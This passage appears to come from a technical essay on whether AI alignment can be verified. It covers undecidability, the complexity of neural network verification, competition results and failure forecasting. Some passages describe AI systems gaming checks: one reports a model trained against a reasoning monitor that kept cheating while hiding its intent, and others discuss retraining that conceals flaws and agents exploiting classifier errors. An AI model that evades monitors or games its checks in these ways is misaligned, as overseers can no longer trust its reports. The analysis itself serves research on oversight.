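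The method fails in practice even for very small memories. A 300-bit memory, which holds 37 characters of plain text, has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, puts the number of atoms in the observable universe at about 10⁸⁰, so the memory has about 20 billion possible states for every atom. A computer that ran a billion billion steps a second would need more than 6 × 10⁶⁴ years to go through them. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits, and the number of its possible states has 41 billion digits.

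Some machines with a large number of states are easy to judge from their code, such as one that passes through each of its million states once and then stops. A count of 2³⁰⁰ states is therefore an obstacle only if some programs can't be judged without running them.

### What an always-correct checker must spend

Pérez-Acle proves that such programs exist. His budget theorem concerns whether a program performs the forbidden operation within a time limit of *T* steps. A checker can always find the answer by running the program for *T* steps. Suppose there is a faster checker, *D*, that always answers and is never wrong.

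1. Write a program *d* that contains *D* and can use its own code, as Kleene's recursion theorem allows.
2. *d* runs *D* on the question "Will *d* perform the forbidden operation within *T* steps?"
3. If *D* answers no, *d* performs the operation at once. If *D* answers yes, *d* does nothing.
4. If *D*'s answer arrives while *d* still has time to act, *D* is wrong whichever answer it gave.
5. *D* is never wrong, so its answer must arrive too late. *D* therefore spends about *T* steps on this question, apart from a constant factor for the cost of running one program inside another.

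The correct answer about *d* is then no, because its time runs out before it does anything.

The program *d* is short because, apart from the fixed code of *D*, it mainly has to contain the number *T*. A limit of a million takes only 20 binary digits to write, and a limit of 2³⁰⁰ takes about 300, so a few extra lines of code can force an always-correct checker to run for longer than is plausibly physically possible.

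Pérez-Acle ran the construction against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the whole limit was right about its own adversary every time, but took *T* + 1 steps. The other seven were wrong about theirs at every limit. They included one that simulated the program for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation.

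He also applies the theorem to finite machines by setting *T* to 2ᵐ. However, *d* contains the checker, so it needs at least as much memory as the checker does, which may be far more than *m* bits. For programs that do fit into *m* bits, he proves that a checker that is always correct about all of them needs at least about *m* bits of memory itself. If it needed clearly fewer, *d* would fit into *m* bits too, and the checker would be wrong about one of the programs it has to judge. Roughly 2*m* bits are enough, since the checker can use half to hold a copy of the machine and half to count its steps.

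The time such a checker needs is less certain. Every known general method takes exponential time in the worst case, but proving that this is unavoidable would also prove that two classes of problems, P and PSPACE, are different. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* still treated whether P equals PSPACE as an open question in June 2026.

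The budget theorem applies only to checkers that never err and never abstain. For example, a checker could approve every program whose text doesn't contain the forbidden operation and answer "don't know" about the rest. It would never be wrong and would take no longer than reading the code, but it would abstain on *d*, which contains the operation. The Linux kernel's verifier likewise gives up after a million instructions. The theorem also doesn't limit average running time, and Pérez-Acle found that random programs rarely need long checks.

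A time limit is useful even when nobody predicts what a program will do. On Ethereum, a network of computers that runs programs submitted by strangers, each transaction has a budget of computation called gas, and the program stops when the gas runs out. Similarly, a sandbox can run a program for *T* steps and block the forbidden operation if the program attempts it. The budget theorem implies that, in the worst case, no always-correct check of the code can use much less computation than running the program for *T* steps.

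### A guarantee for every finite machine

Melo and colleagues propose building AI only from models that always halt, and accept that alignment then becomes decidable but intractable. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this only moves the undecidability elsewhere. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them.

Some statements are true in every finite structure but not in infinite ones. Suppose every computer in a network sends its backup to exactly one computer, and no computer receives two backups. In a finite network, every computer must then receive one. In an infinite row of computers, each could send its backup to the next, and the first would receive none. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is that no program can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. The proof again uses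 halting:

1. For any Turing machine *M*, write a sentence which says that the objects form a complete record of a run of *M* that ends with *M* halting. The sentence describes the order of the steps, the starting tape, the effect of each entry in *M*'s table, and the halting state.
2. If *M* halts, the record of its run is finite, so the sentence is true in some finite structure. If *M* never halts, the sentence is true in none.
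3. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when *M* never halts.
4. A program that listed all such truths would sooner or later confirm every case of non-halting, which no program can do.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that people can in principle check one fixed finite system, but no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite hardware configurations. He argues that this wider guarantee is necessary for an AGI because it might turn itself into any of those configurations.

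The theorem is correct, but it depends on configurations having no size limit. With any limit, such as the number of atoms in the Earth, there are only finitely many configurations, so the problem is decidable, however slow the check would be. The physical world imposes such a limit because it contains neither an infinite tape nor an unlimited supply of larger computers.

People sometimes want a guarantee that holds for systems of every size. For example, a protocol for exchanging messages should work for any number of computers. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen showed in 1986 that no program can decide, for every protocol, whether it does. But engineers regularly prove that particular protocols do, by showing that the protocol works for the smallest network and that adding one more computer never breaks it. Similarly, a filter that cuts off every output at 100 characters enforces that limit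 on hardware of any size.

Operators also don't run all possible configurations at once. They need a guarantee for the current configuration, and another for the next one before the system switches to it. Keeping up with a system that rebuilt itself often would be a serious practical problem, but Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't determine whether operators could do it.

Gumbau Mezquita's other argument about finite systems is closer to the real difficulty. He argues that checking even one fixed structure can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. He compares this to chess, which has a finite number of positions, about 10⁴⁴ by his figure, but too many for any computer to examine. The argument assumes that safety requirements for a self-improving AI need an unusually expressive logic, but a rule such as "never spend more than £100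 a day" doesn't need one. He also says that, if P and PSPACE differ, some requirements can't be checked in less than exponential time. But that assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and a procedure's running time can grow faster than any polynomial and still slower than an exponential.

### How hard it is to check a neural network

A network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers always halts, so the theory of undecidable problems is of little use in analyzing it. The relevant results concern how fast that work grows with the size of the network.

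Most of them are about networks of ReLU neurons. Such a neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The standard problem starts with a box of inputs, in which each input number can vary within a given range, and a set of bad outputs described by linear inequalities. The verifier has to determine whether any input in the box produces a bad output.

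Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if anyone given suitable evidence can quickly check that the answer is "yes". Here the evidence is an input that produces the bad output, and checking it takes one run of the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no known method solves them in polynomial time in the worst case.

The problem is hard because neurons can do logic. If *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, then max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, so it computes "and". Similarly, 1 − *x* computes "not". A network can therefore evaluate any logical formula, and deciding whether some input makes a formula true is NP-complete. The box also contains intermediate values such as 0.4, for which these expressions could fail to work as logic. The definition of a bad output can exclude those values by requiring *x* − max(0,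 2*x* − 1) to be zero for each input, because between 0 and 1 this expression is zero only at the two ends.

Each ReLU neuron is either on or off. Once a verifier assumes a setting for every neuron, the remaining problem is linear and quick to solve, but *n* neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of settings. Katz's team worked on networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLU neurons each, which in principle allow as many combinations as a 300-bit machine has states. The team still proved properties of these networks, because a verifier can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once.

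Yao proves a complementary result for any architecture that can represent arbitrary logical formulas. The problem is to decide whether every output of an AI policy is harmless. A given function rates each output for harm, so the checker doesn't have to predict consequences. Yao turns a formula into a policy that is harmless on all inputs exactly when the formula is always true. This makes the problem coNP-complete, which means that a "no" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly, namely an input that produces a harmful output.

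Yao extends the theorem to systems that may sometimes fail, provided the tolerated failure rate is below the smallest possible nonzero rate, which is 1 in 2ᵐ for a system with *m* binary inputs. A tolerance of one failure in a billion is too high for the theorem to apply when *m* is 30 or more, because 1/2ᵐ is then less than a billionth. Yao mistakenly says that the theorem covers this tolerance for any sufficiently complex system. Sampling is enough to test for it. If three billion randomly drawn inputs produce no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion. That is a great deal of testing, and it gives no assurance if the real inputs are unlike the test inputs, but the amount doesn't grow exponentially with the system.

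In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) shows that deciding whether a system has an alignment property on all possible inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward ReLU networks, which pass information through their layers once, and undecidable for Turing-complete architectures. Agarwal places current language models in the NP-hard group because they have a fixed *context window*, the longest text they can take in at once, and calculate with numbers of limited precision. By this account, Rice's theorem does not apply to such a model on its own.

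Agarwal also argues that no fast procedure can be both sound and complete, because it can examine only finitely many inputs. The example is a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold. The classifier counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 agree on every input outside the range between those numbers, so a tester who never tries an input in that range can't tell them apart. The argument is correct about testing, but a verifier can also read the classifier's parameters and look up the threshold.

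*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) proves that it can take a very large number of labelled examples to establish, by testing alone, that a trained system computes exactly the intended function. For some circuits of simple threshold gates, one gate more than necessary can make this number exponential in the number of input bits, n. The extra gate might, for instance, make the circuit wrong on just one of the 2ⁿ possible input combinations, and only testing that combination would reveal the error. Tolerating a fixed share of errors reduces the number of tests needed but can leave a huge number of failures undetected. A circuit with 64 input bits that is right on 99.9% of the possible combinations can still be wrong on about 18 quadrillion.

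Großmann's *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites several of these complexity results as evidence that nobody can certify alignment in general, but adds that they don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

### Very long texts and repeated passes

Language models are *transformers*, networks in which a mechanism called attention lets the calculation at each position in a text draw on other positions. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simplified kind in which each position draws on only one other, the one with the highest score, whereas real models blend information from many. They treat the transformer as a test that accepts some texts and rejects others, and ask whether it accepts at least one text, of any length.

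This problem is EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case, any general method needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. Checking whether two transformers accept the same texts is equally hard.

The reason is that a small transformer can be built to accept only enormous texts. One example from Bergsträßer and colleagues accepts only texts made of blocks numbered 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, and it uses attention to check that each number is one more than the last. With *n*-digit numbers, the text needs 2ⁿ blocks. They also build transformers that arrange such blocks in rows and columns and compare them in both directions. The size of these transformers grows only polynomially with *n*, but the shortest text they accept has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For *n* = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols.

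If "accepts" stands for "misbehaves", a transformer of this sort is unsafe in theory, but the text that triggers the misbehavior is too long for anyone to type or for a model with a million-token context window to read. With a fixed window of ordinary length, anyone who has found a bad text can confirm it by running the model, so the problem is in NP. It is still hard in the worst case, but far less so. Bergsträßer and colleagues also report that Marco Sälzer's group proved verification undecidable for more realistic forms of attention, in models that have no information about position and whose numbers can have any finite number of digits. Real hardware fixes the number of digits in advance.

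The same pattern appears when a network runs repeatedly on its own output. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study ReLU networks that have at most four neurons in each layer and turn four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones. They prove that for every Turing machine there is such a network that simulates it step by step.

The network stores the machine's tape in the base-4 digits of its numbers, using the digit 1 for a 0 on the tape and 3 for a 1. A number that begins with 1 lies between ¼ and ½, and a number that begins with 3 lies between ¾ and 1. Because of the gap between ½ and ¾, two neurons can read the tape's first symbol from a number *x* by computing max(0, 4*x* − 2) − max(0, 4*x* − 3), which is 0 in the lower range and 1 in the upper one. Ordinary binary has no such gap, and a network whose output changes continuously can't jump from 0 to 1 at ½.

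Most points in a box of inputs are not valid tapes. As soon as the simulated machine reads an invalid digit, the fourth number rises above zero and stays there. The result therefore applies to the boxes of inputs that practical verifiers use.

The problem Bournez and colleagues consider is whether any starting point in one region leads to a second region. Its difficulty depends on how many passes the network may make:

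| Passes allowed | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One | NP-complete |
| Up to *T*, where *T* counts fully towards the size of the problem | NP-complete |
| Up to *T*, where only the digits of *T* count | NEXP-complete: even checking a proposed answer can take exponential time |
| No limit | Undecidable |

Making a network narrow therefore doesn't make it easy to verify, but limiting the number of passes makes verification much easier. The undecidable case also requires exact arithmetic with unlimited digits. If a computer stores each of the four numbers in 32 bits, the system has at most 2¹²⁸ states and must eventually repeat.

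### What tools and outside memory change

An agent's software calls its model repeatedly and lets the model save files to read later. Suppose an agent has to add two numbers that are too long for its context window. It can read one digit of each from a file, write down their sum, note whether to carry a 1, and move to the next pair. The model acts like a Turing machine's transition table, and the files act like its tape.

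With unlimited storage, a suitable model could carry out any computation in this way. The halting theorem then applies even to a single fixed model, because the files it starts with can vary without limit. Real storage is limited, so the finite-state argument still applies, and every question about the agent is decidable in principle. But a one-terabyte disk holds eight trillion bits, so the number of its possible states has about 2.4 trillion digits.

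Tools also change what a verifier has to examine. To check a model alone, a verifier needs the weights and a description of the possible texts. An agent's behaviour also depends on its files, the programs it writes and whatever other computers send back. The verifier could assume that a website might return anything, which is safe but makes it reject many harmless agents. Otherwise it needs a reliable description of what the website will return, which people rarely have.

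Pérez-Acle offers three tests for whether his theorems apply to an agent. The agent must write code in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time. The rule must concern the code's visible behavior, not how the code is written. And people must require evidence that a machine can check. An ordinary coding agent can meet all three. If its operator stops every program after ten minutes, the agent no longer meets the first test, and the budget theorem applies instead.

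### What network verifiers can do now

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Eleven teams entered thirteen tools, most of which ran on a rented computer with a single graphics processor.

Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A typical task gives the tool an image classifier, one image, and a limit on how much each pixel may change. The tool must prove that no permitted change alters the label, or find one that does. The time limits for all the tasks in one benchmark can total at most six hours.

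A correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. A tool that is less than 93.75% sure does better to abstain. These rules favour the kind of checker that the budget theorem allows, which is fast and reliable but doesn't always answer.

The simplest way to bound a network's output is to work out a range for each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. The resulting range can be wider than necessary. Suppose two neurons both copy an input *x* between 0 and 1, and the network outputs 1 plus the first neuron minus the second. The output is always 1, but the method gives a range from 0 to 2 because it doesn't account for the two neurons always having equal values. If the verifier treats *x* below 0.5 and *x* above 0.5 as separate cases, the range narrows to between 0.5 and 1.5.

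Agarwal tried the simple method on a network with 32 hidden neurons, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever its two inputs were both between 0.5 and 1. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of that region but was inconclusive for the larger boxes. For the whole region, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002. The network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so the property may not have held everywhere.

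The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines better bounds with splitting into cases:

1. It bounds each neuron by linear functions of the inputs, which keep track of much of how neurons vary together.
2. If these bounds exclude every bad output, it has proved the property.
3. If not, it picks a neuron that could be either on or off, treats the two cases separately, and calculates new bounds for each.
4. It continues until it has settled every case, found a bad input or run out of time.

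In the worst case this still leads to 2ⁿ cases. It works well when the bounds settle large groups of cases early.

The 2026 benchmarks ranged from the collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons to VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters. They also included small vision transformers, although Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers in general as "largely out of reach" of such tools. Many of the properties concern robustness to small input changes, and others are safety constraints on a network's output. A new specification language lets people state properties that involve several networks.

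Even a successful proof may not fully describe the network that people run, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while computers round. Ladner and colleagues explain that an input very close to the boundary of a property can count as a violation on one computer and not on another. The 2026 rules require a reported input to lie exactly within the permitted region, but they give full points if the output misses the bad set by no more than 0.0001. Such a near miss doesn't count as refuting another tool's proof. For a language model whose rounding depends on how many other people are using the server, a proof would have to allow for every order in which the software might add its numbers.

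The open model Qwen3-235B has about 1,700 times as many parameters as VGG-16, and the leading companies don't publish the sizes of their strongest models. The properties to be proved differ even more than the sizes. A robustness proof for VGG-16 covers small changes to one picture, while a safety proof for a language model would have to cover every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of just 100 tokens. Nearly identical prompts can also have very different meanings, since changing "now" to "not" can reverse an instruction. An image classifier's label is easy to express as an inequality between its outputs, but nobody has yet specified harm in this way.

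## Whether the hard cases are common or have to be constructed

Verifiers can often prove properties of a neural network even though the general problem is NP-complete, because a worst-case theorem guarantees only that hard cases exist. The proof usually constructs one hard case for each method, and that case may be very unusual. For example, the shortest program Pérez-Acle built to escape a sound rulebook has just over 1,000 characters. The chance of producing it by typing 1,000 random characters from an alphabet of 100 is less than one in 10¹⁹⁹⁹. Other hard programs exist, but the theorem does not establish how many.

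How common the hard cases are can depend on the programming language. In 2006 Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov studied a standard kind of Turing machine that has a tape with a left end and stops if it runs off that end. They proved that a simple method correctly decides halting for a share of these machines that approaches 100% as the number of states grows, because nearly all of them run off the tape before they enter any internal state twice. For some other languages, however, in which programs are almost as short as possible, logicians have proved that every method fails on a share of programs that stays above some fixed positive number, no matter how long the programs become.

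### Random programs

Pérez-Acle measured how often a short test fails on random programs. He drew 2.2 million programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps, between 4 and 4,096, and approved it if it had not performed the forbidden operation by then. To determine the correct answers, he counted a program as safe or unsafe only when he could establish which it was, for example because it halted or returned to an earlier configuration.

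Of the programs, 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test caught every unsafe program with four instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. For unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

Longer tests did so well because random programs that break the rule usually break it almost at once. At every program length, half of them had broken it by the sixth step, and of those with 24 instructions, 99% had broken it by step 21. These delays grow with program length, and Pérez-Acle proves that no fixed number of steps is enough for programs of every size.

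The result was different for the confidentiality rule, where the test ran each program once with each value of the secret bit and rejected it if the two published sequences differed when time ran out. With 64 steps or more, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length. Running it for longer didn't help. It wrongly rejected 5,433 programs with 1,024 steps and 5,434 with 4,096.

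Each of those programs published the same endless, repeating sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds. Suppose a program publishes a zero every third step for one secret and every fifth step for the other. After 60 steps, one run has published 20 zeros and the other 12. Timing doesn't matter under the rule, so the program complies, but the two records differ in length at almost every point where the test might stop. A test that compared the records only up to the length of the shorter one would approve this program, but it would also approve a program that published zeros for one secret and nothing for the other, which breaks the rule.

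Random programs are a poor guide to the ones people run, as Pérez-Acle warns. He excluded the programs that none of his methods could settle, and the hardest cases are most likely to be among those. Useful programs also often wait before they act. A backup program that deletes copies older than a year makes its first deletion after a year, so a test of a few thousand steps would miss it, even though the programmer wasn't trying to evade any test. But people usually write programs that their colleagues can follow, which can make ordinary code easier to analyse than a random program of the same length.

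Trained networks resemble random programs even less. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to improve its score, so the network's behaviour depends on how that score is calculated.

### What automatic tools can solve

Better evidence comes from tools that work on problems known to be hard in general. A *satisfiability solver* looks for values that make a logical formula true. A formula with *n* variables has 2ⁿ possible combinations of values. Modern solvers guess the value of one variable, work out what follows, and guess again. When they reach a contradiction, they record which guesses caused it and never repeat that combination, which can rule out an enormous number of cases at once.

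The best solver in the main track of the 2026 SAT Competition solved 276 problems, with up to 5,000 seconds for each, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, a research group that took part. The competition planned to use 300 to 600 problems, according to its *Competition Tracks*, so the best solver solved between 46% and 92% of them. The group's own solver was allowed 32 times as much computation, running on 800 processor cores for up to 200 seconds per problem, and solved 301. The gain of only 25 problems suggests that many of the remaining ones are far harder.

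These rates don't measure how common hard formulas are in practice, because the SAT Competition deliberately includes many problems of medium difficulty. Each team in the main track must submit 20 new problems, and at least ten of them must take an older solver more than a minute and the team's own solver less than an hour.

Automatic termination provers try to prove that a program always stops, which is an undecidable problem. Many look for a whole number that falls every time a loop repeats but can't go below zero. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, *a* and *b*, repeatedly replaces them with *b* and the remainder of *a* divided by *b*. The remainder is always smaller than *b*, so we can tell without running the program that the second number keeps falling and the loop has to end.

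*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) gives the results of a large contest between software verifiers. The termination category had 2,146 C programs, and the SV-COMP (2026) results page lists 1,346 of them as always stopping and 800 as able to run forever.

| Tool | Programs solved | Share | Wrong proofs of termination |
|---|---|---|---|
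| PROTON | 1,780 | 83% | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 1,558 | 73% | 0 |
| AProVE | 1,011 | 47% | 0 |

PROTON made one mistake in the other direction, reporting that a program could run forever when it couldn't.

Results were worse on code from real software. In a category that covers several properties and includes many Linux device drivers, the winner, Mopsa, solved 1,920 of 4,394 tasks, or 44%. The category includes 836 tasks based on an Intel security module, and no tool scored more than 71 of 1,014 possible points on them. A tool can also do well on only some kinds of code. On tasks about whether Linux drivers terminate, PROTON scored 37 of 257 possible points, while UAutomizer scored 201.

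Undecidability doesn't explain these failures. Every task in the contest comes with an expected answer, so somebody had already judged whether the program had the property. The programs may have been too large for the tools or have used features the tools handle badly.

Another contest deals with *term rewriting systems*, sets of rules for replacing one expression with another, such as *x* + 0 with *x*. *The Annotated Dependency Pair Framework for Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Term Rewriting* (2024) reports that the tool AProVE proved termination for 1,031 of the 1,512 systems in the standard collection, or 68%. Some of the others don't terminate, so no tool could have reached 100%.

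*Semantic Path Orders are Generalized Weighted Path Orders* (2026) describes a deliberately constructed hard case. Its first author wrote a secret problem for the 2026 contest, and only the authors' tool, Mint, proved that it terminates. AProVE, which had proved termination for 1,036 other systems, failed on it. A person who knows how the leading tools work can therefore write a problem that they fail to solve, although another tool may still solve it.

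### Whether safe policies have measure zero

Yao argues that hard cases are common and safe systems are the rare exception. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an output to every input, and Yao claims that the set of safe policies a ReLU network can represent has *measure zero*, meaning that it takes up no volume. For example, a line on a square board has no area, so a dart that lands at a random point has zero probability of hitting it. By this reasoning, a network with randomly chosen weights is almost never safe.

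A directed search can still easily reach a set of measure zero. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and outputs (*a* − *b*)*x* for each input *x*. It counts as safe only if its output is always 0, which requires *a* = *b*. The safe models form a line in the plane of weights, and random draws will practically never land on it. But a training step that reduces (*a* − *b*)² can replace both weights with their average. If the weights start at 3 and 7, one such step changes both to 5, which makes the model safe.

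Yao also claims that almost every training path will miss the safe set. This argument assumes that the set is even thinner, like a single point in a plane, and that training follows a typical path with no destination, but training does aim at one. If each step halves the distance to the point, a model that starts at distance 1 is within a millionth of it after 20 steps. It never reaches the point exactly, so whether training succeeds depends on how close to the point a model must be to count as safe.

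Even a small tolerance usually gives the safe set a positive volume. If a difference of up to 0.01 between *a* and *b* does no harm, the safe models fill a narrow strip instead of a line. Yao says that the theorem also covers policies that are safe with a margin, but the proof contains a mistake. It takes a safe network and finds a nearby one with a smaller margin. But if the first network's margin is larger than required, every network close enough to it also has a sufficient margin, and these networks fill a region with positive volume.

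A single neuron provides a counterexample. Suppose it outputs max(0, *wx* + *b*) for inputs *x* between 0 and 1, and any output above zero is harmful. The neuron is safe exactly when *b* and *w* + *b* are both zero or less. If *w* and *b* are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the neuron is safe 37.5% of the time. Adding a safety margin, by requiring it to be harmless for every input from −0.1 to 1.1, lowers the figure only to about 35%.

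Yao's own experiment doesn't fit the claim either. Of 50,000 randomly drawn linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold of 0.01. If such policies had measure zero, the sample would almost certainly have contained none.

Another of Yao's calculations counts functions instead of measuring volume. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that answer yes or no to each of the 1,024 possible 10-bit inputs. If only one of them is safe, the safe fraction is about one in 10³⁰⁸. The fraction is this small almost entirely because the calculation assumes that just one function is safe. If only ten of the inputs had one harmful answer each, and either answer was acceptable for the rest, one function in 1,024 would be safe.

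Training might still find safe policies even where they are extremely rare. Yao estimates that finding a safe network with a million weights by random sampling would take around 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ attempts. Random sampling would also practically never produce a network that writes grammatical English, yet companies routinely train such networks because they can measure how well a network predicts text and adjust its weights to improve it. In the example with two weights, training succeeded because the score measured harm exactly. Developers have no such score for a language model, and training with an imperfect one may not produce a safe policy.

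### When something selects for hard cases

The reassuring figures for random programs assume that nothing favours the cases a checker gets wrong. Suppose a coding system keeps submitting random unsafe programs with 24 instructions to a gatekeeper that uses Pérez-Acle's 32-step test. The test misses 0.2% of them, so at ten submissions a second, one gets through in less than a minute on average. Unless somebody reacts to the rejections, a lower error rate would only delay this.

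A search that uses information about the checker can find hard cases much faster than random attempts. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make image classifiers mislabel pictures by changing the pixels too slightly for people to see. Random changes of the same size rarely have this effect, but the researchers used the network's calculations to find changes that did. Programs like Pérez-Acle's adversaries are the extreme case, because he built each one to contradict a particular checker.

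Yao argues that average results offer little comfort because a capable system whose goals conflict with human values will look for the edge cases its overseers missed, so every deployment becomes a worst case. This is the strongest answer to people who rely on hard cases being rare, but it depends on conditions that don't always hold. The system has to gain something by getting past the checker. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests can benefit from errors in the tests, but a chess program, however well it plays, has no use for errors in a building's fire alarm. The system also needs either knowledge of how the checker works or many chances to try.

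Training can select for behaviour that checkers miss even if the system has no plan to deceive anyone. Suppose 10% of the models a company trains have a dangerous flaw, and its test catches 99% of the flawed ones. If the company discards every model that fails, only about 0.1% of those it keeps are flawed. Now suppose it retrains the failed models until they pass, and half of the time this hides the flaw from the test without removing it. About 5% of the models it keeps are then flawed, even though the test has not changed.

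In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a real example. They trained a model on coding tasks, had a second model read its written reasoning, and penalised the first model when the second found signs that it was planning to cheat. With enough of this training, the model often still cheated but no longer revealed its intentions in the reasoning, because it could avoid the penalty by hiding them as well as by working honestly.

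If a verifier is sound, no amount of searching will find a program that it approves but that lacks the property. A search can still exploit an error in the verifier's code, as Manfred Paul did with the Linux kernel's verifier, or find a program that causes harm the property doesn't cover. It can also produce useful programs for which the verifier can't determine whether the property holds, and people then face pressure to allow them anyway. Tests and trained classifiers are more vulnerable to this kind of search, because they can approve a system that has the fault they are meant to detect. Yao argues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no alignment method that preserves systems' capabilities can make the safety of every resulting system practical to verify.

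Designers can also select for easy cases. If a coding system gets a reward only when a sound verifier accepts its program within a minute, training favours programs that are easy to verify. Linux programmers already make their code easier to verify when they rewrite code that the kernel's verifier rejected.

AI can improve the checkers too. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes SATLUTION, a system that rewrites the code of satisfiability solvers and keeps the versions that perform best. It used only solvers and problems from the 2024 SAT Competition, but in the researchers' own tests its best solvers solved more of the 2025 problems than that year's winner, and were faster on average.

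Both methods require a property that a machine can check reliably. If developers reward an agent for writing emails that a trained classifier labels honest, the agent can earn the reward by writing honest emails or by finding misleading ones that the classifier mislabels. A stronger classifier makes those misleading emails harder to find, but nobody can yet prove that none remain.

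## What can be predicted and changed inside present language models

Developers can measure how often a language model's emails are misleading, forecast how that rate will change, and look inside the model for the cause, though nobody can prove that its emails will be honest. Success at these tasks can't refute people who call control categorically impossible, because most of them are talking about guarantees for far more capable systems. But it is relevant to a premise behind several of their arguments, that nobody can learn much about what a large trained network will do except by running it.

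### Forecasting averages

The most reliable forecasts are of a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and developers average this over a large sample. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

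Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens in the training text, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Hoffmann's team estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Ten times as many parameters therefore cut the second term by a little more than half, and ten times as much text cuts the third by a little less than half.

A developer can estimate the constants from small runs and then calculate the loss of a large run before paying for it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues found a similar regularity in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. They used the earlier part of a very large run to predict the model's scores later in that run.

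A developer can learn little about any particular behaviour from a model's low loss. A model that gave a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million would have almost the same loss as a model that never did.

Benchmark scores are harder to forecast. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reported in 2025 that performance improved along a simple, predictable curve on only 39% of the tasks they examined, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. All-or-nothing scoring is one source of surprises. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and any wrong step spoils the answer. If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95%, the share of such problems it solves rises from about 11% to about 60%. Someone could have predicted this jump by measuring the individual steps, but would probably have missed it by looking only at final answers.

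### Forecasting rare failures

A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts before it receives billions a day, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can still happen often in use. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a method developed mainly at Anthropic for forecasting such failures from a small test:

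1. For each test prompt, estimate its *elicitation probability* *p*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses nearly every time can still have a small *p*.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates them to the logarithm of the number of prompts.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

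The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that gives a straight line.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If that continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 will have a probability of about one in 60.

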